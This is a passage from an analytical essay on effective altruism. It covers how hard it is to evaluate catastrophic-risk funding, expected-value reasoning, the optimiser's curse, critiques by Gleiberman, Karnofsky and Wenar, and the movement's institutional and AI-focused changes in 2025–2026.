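Nobody could measure what the Wytham workshops achieved, because many of them concerned dangers that may never arrive. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement directed roughly $416 million in 2019, with 44 per cent going to global health and about 10 per cent each to risks from AI and from pandemics. If work on such risks succeeds, a catastrophe doesn't happen, and researchers can't observe whether it would have happened without the work. They can count papers, laws and trained specialists, but these counts don't show whether the work helped, just as PlayPumps International's count of pumps didn't show whether the pumps helped. The movement's warning about givers who never find out whether they helped therefore applies to its own donors who fund this work.

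Its defenders appeal to expected value, meaning the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. At $4,000 a life, $1 million spent on nets saves 250 people. Suppose the same sum, spent on research, lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by an amount *x*. The two are equally good when:

*8,000,000,000 × x = 250*, so *x* ≈ 0.00000003

A reduction in risk of three in a hundred million is enough, even before counting future generations. Someone who refuses to fund anything without a trial would also have to refuse to fund arms-control talks. This is a good argument for spending something on such risks.

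The argument is weaker for any particular grant, because nobody can tell whether *x* is three in a hundred million, a hundredth of that, or negative. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, partly to influence how seriously the organization took safety. Effective altruists still disagree about whether the money reduced the danger or brought it closer.

Comparing causes by their estimated value also runs into what statisticians call the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten programmes each do exactly 100 units of good. The best-looking programme will appear on average to do about 115 if the estimates typically miss by 10 units, and about 177 if they typically miss by 50. A donor who always picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to choose the causes measured least accurately. GiveWell guards against this by discounting weak evidence. For example, it counted only 13 per cent of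 deworming's measured effect on income. An averted catastrophe has no measured effect to discount, so the size of the discount is a guess.

### Two meanings of "doing good"

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks the movement's emphasis on poverty misled people. In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), she argues that "doing good" had two meanings from the start. To the public and newcomers, it meant reducing global poverty. To the core community, it included that but mainly meant reducing existential risk, above all from AI. She describes this second agenda as hidden in plain sight.

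The phrase partly supports the defence, since the core's views appeared on public websites that any newcomer could read. Many insiders joined to fight poverty and changed their minds after hearing the arguments, as one should expect in a movement that compares causes. Donations made to the Against Malaria Foundation through GiveWell paid for bed nets.

Gleiberman's distinction still explains a good deal about Wytham. Buying the house was acceptable by the standards that funders of catastrophic-risk work applied in early 2022. To people who knew the movement from its arguments about guide dogs and Batkid, it looked like what effective altruists had told them not to do. An organisation that recruits with one standard and spends by another gains goodwill from the confusion until someone notices, and then it will look hypocritical even if every member is sincere.

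### Maximising when you may be wrong

Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and was then running Open Philanthropy with Berger, published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argued that a person who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else, including things whose importance they have overlooked. He considered effective altruists especially at risk because they cannot define or measure the good they want to maximise and disagree about what it is. He thought most of them avoided trouble because of their own good judgement and moderation, not because of anything in the ideas themselves.

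An obvious objection is that moderation can excuse anything, since a donor who may stop short of the best charity may also settle for an average one and do a hundredth of the good. Karnofsky's warning is most convincing about how much a person is willing to risk. Someone who looks for the best of ten charities with money already set aside for giving risks, at worst, choosing a poor one, but someone willing to trade honesty for results risks other people's savings. MacAskill's definition applies maximising only to what a person has set aside for doing good, so it does not extend to the money of FTX's customers.

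That boundary would have ruled out the fraud, but it does not resolve Karnofsky's doubt about the goal. It would not have ruled out the purchase of Wytham Abbey, which broke no promise to anyone.

### Harms that donors don't hear about

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, attacks the part of the movement that has the best evidence. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), an essay for *Wired*, he complains that charity evaluators tell donors how many lives their money saves but not whom it may hurt. Medicines have side effects, and cash payments in a violent region can attract robbers. As a test, he proposes that anyone making such decisions should look at someone they love and say they would decide the same way even if that person might be among those harmed.

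GiveWell's longer reports do discuss possible harms. The bed net trials also counted child deaths from every cause, so the 17 per cent reduction already accounts for any deaths the nets caused. Most vaccines and nets would pass Wenar's test, since parents accept the same small risks for their own children every day.

His complaint is stronger where the harm falls on someone who gets none of the benefit, such as a fieldworker robbed of the cash she is carrying. Subtracting her injury from the lives saved gives the right total but doesn't settle what the charity owes her. Disclosing the harms somewhere in a long report is also a poor excuse when the number of lives saved is on the donation page. A donor who sees only that number gets a more flattering picture of herself than the evidence supports.

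### The movement in 2025 and 2026

Effective altruists have changed their institutions a good deal since the scandal. Effective Ventures is handing its projects over to independent organisations and expects to close in 2026 or later, so no single board will again be responsible for so many of them. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it sought to advise donors beyond the couple who had supplied most of its money.

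Effective altruists' priorities have moved further towards results that nobody can yet observe. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well. That October, in the essay *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI*, MacAskill urged the whole movement to take up the same task and to add neglected questions such as the welfare of digital minds and the concentration of power. He also thought that effective altruists had become too anxious about public relations since FTX. Karnofsky had by then joined the AI company Anthropic. People in his position may know the subject best, but their jobs and reputations also depend on judgements that no outsider can check.

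GiveWell has moved in the other direction, putting more work into checking its old predictions against results.
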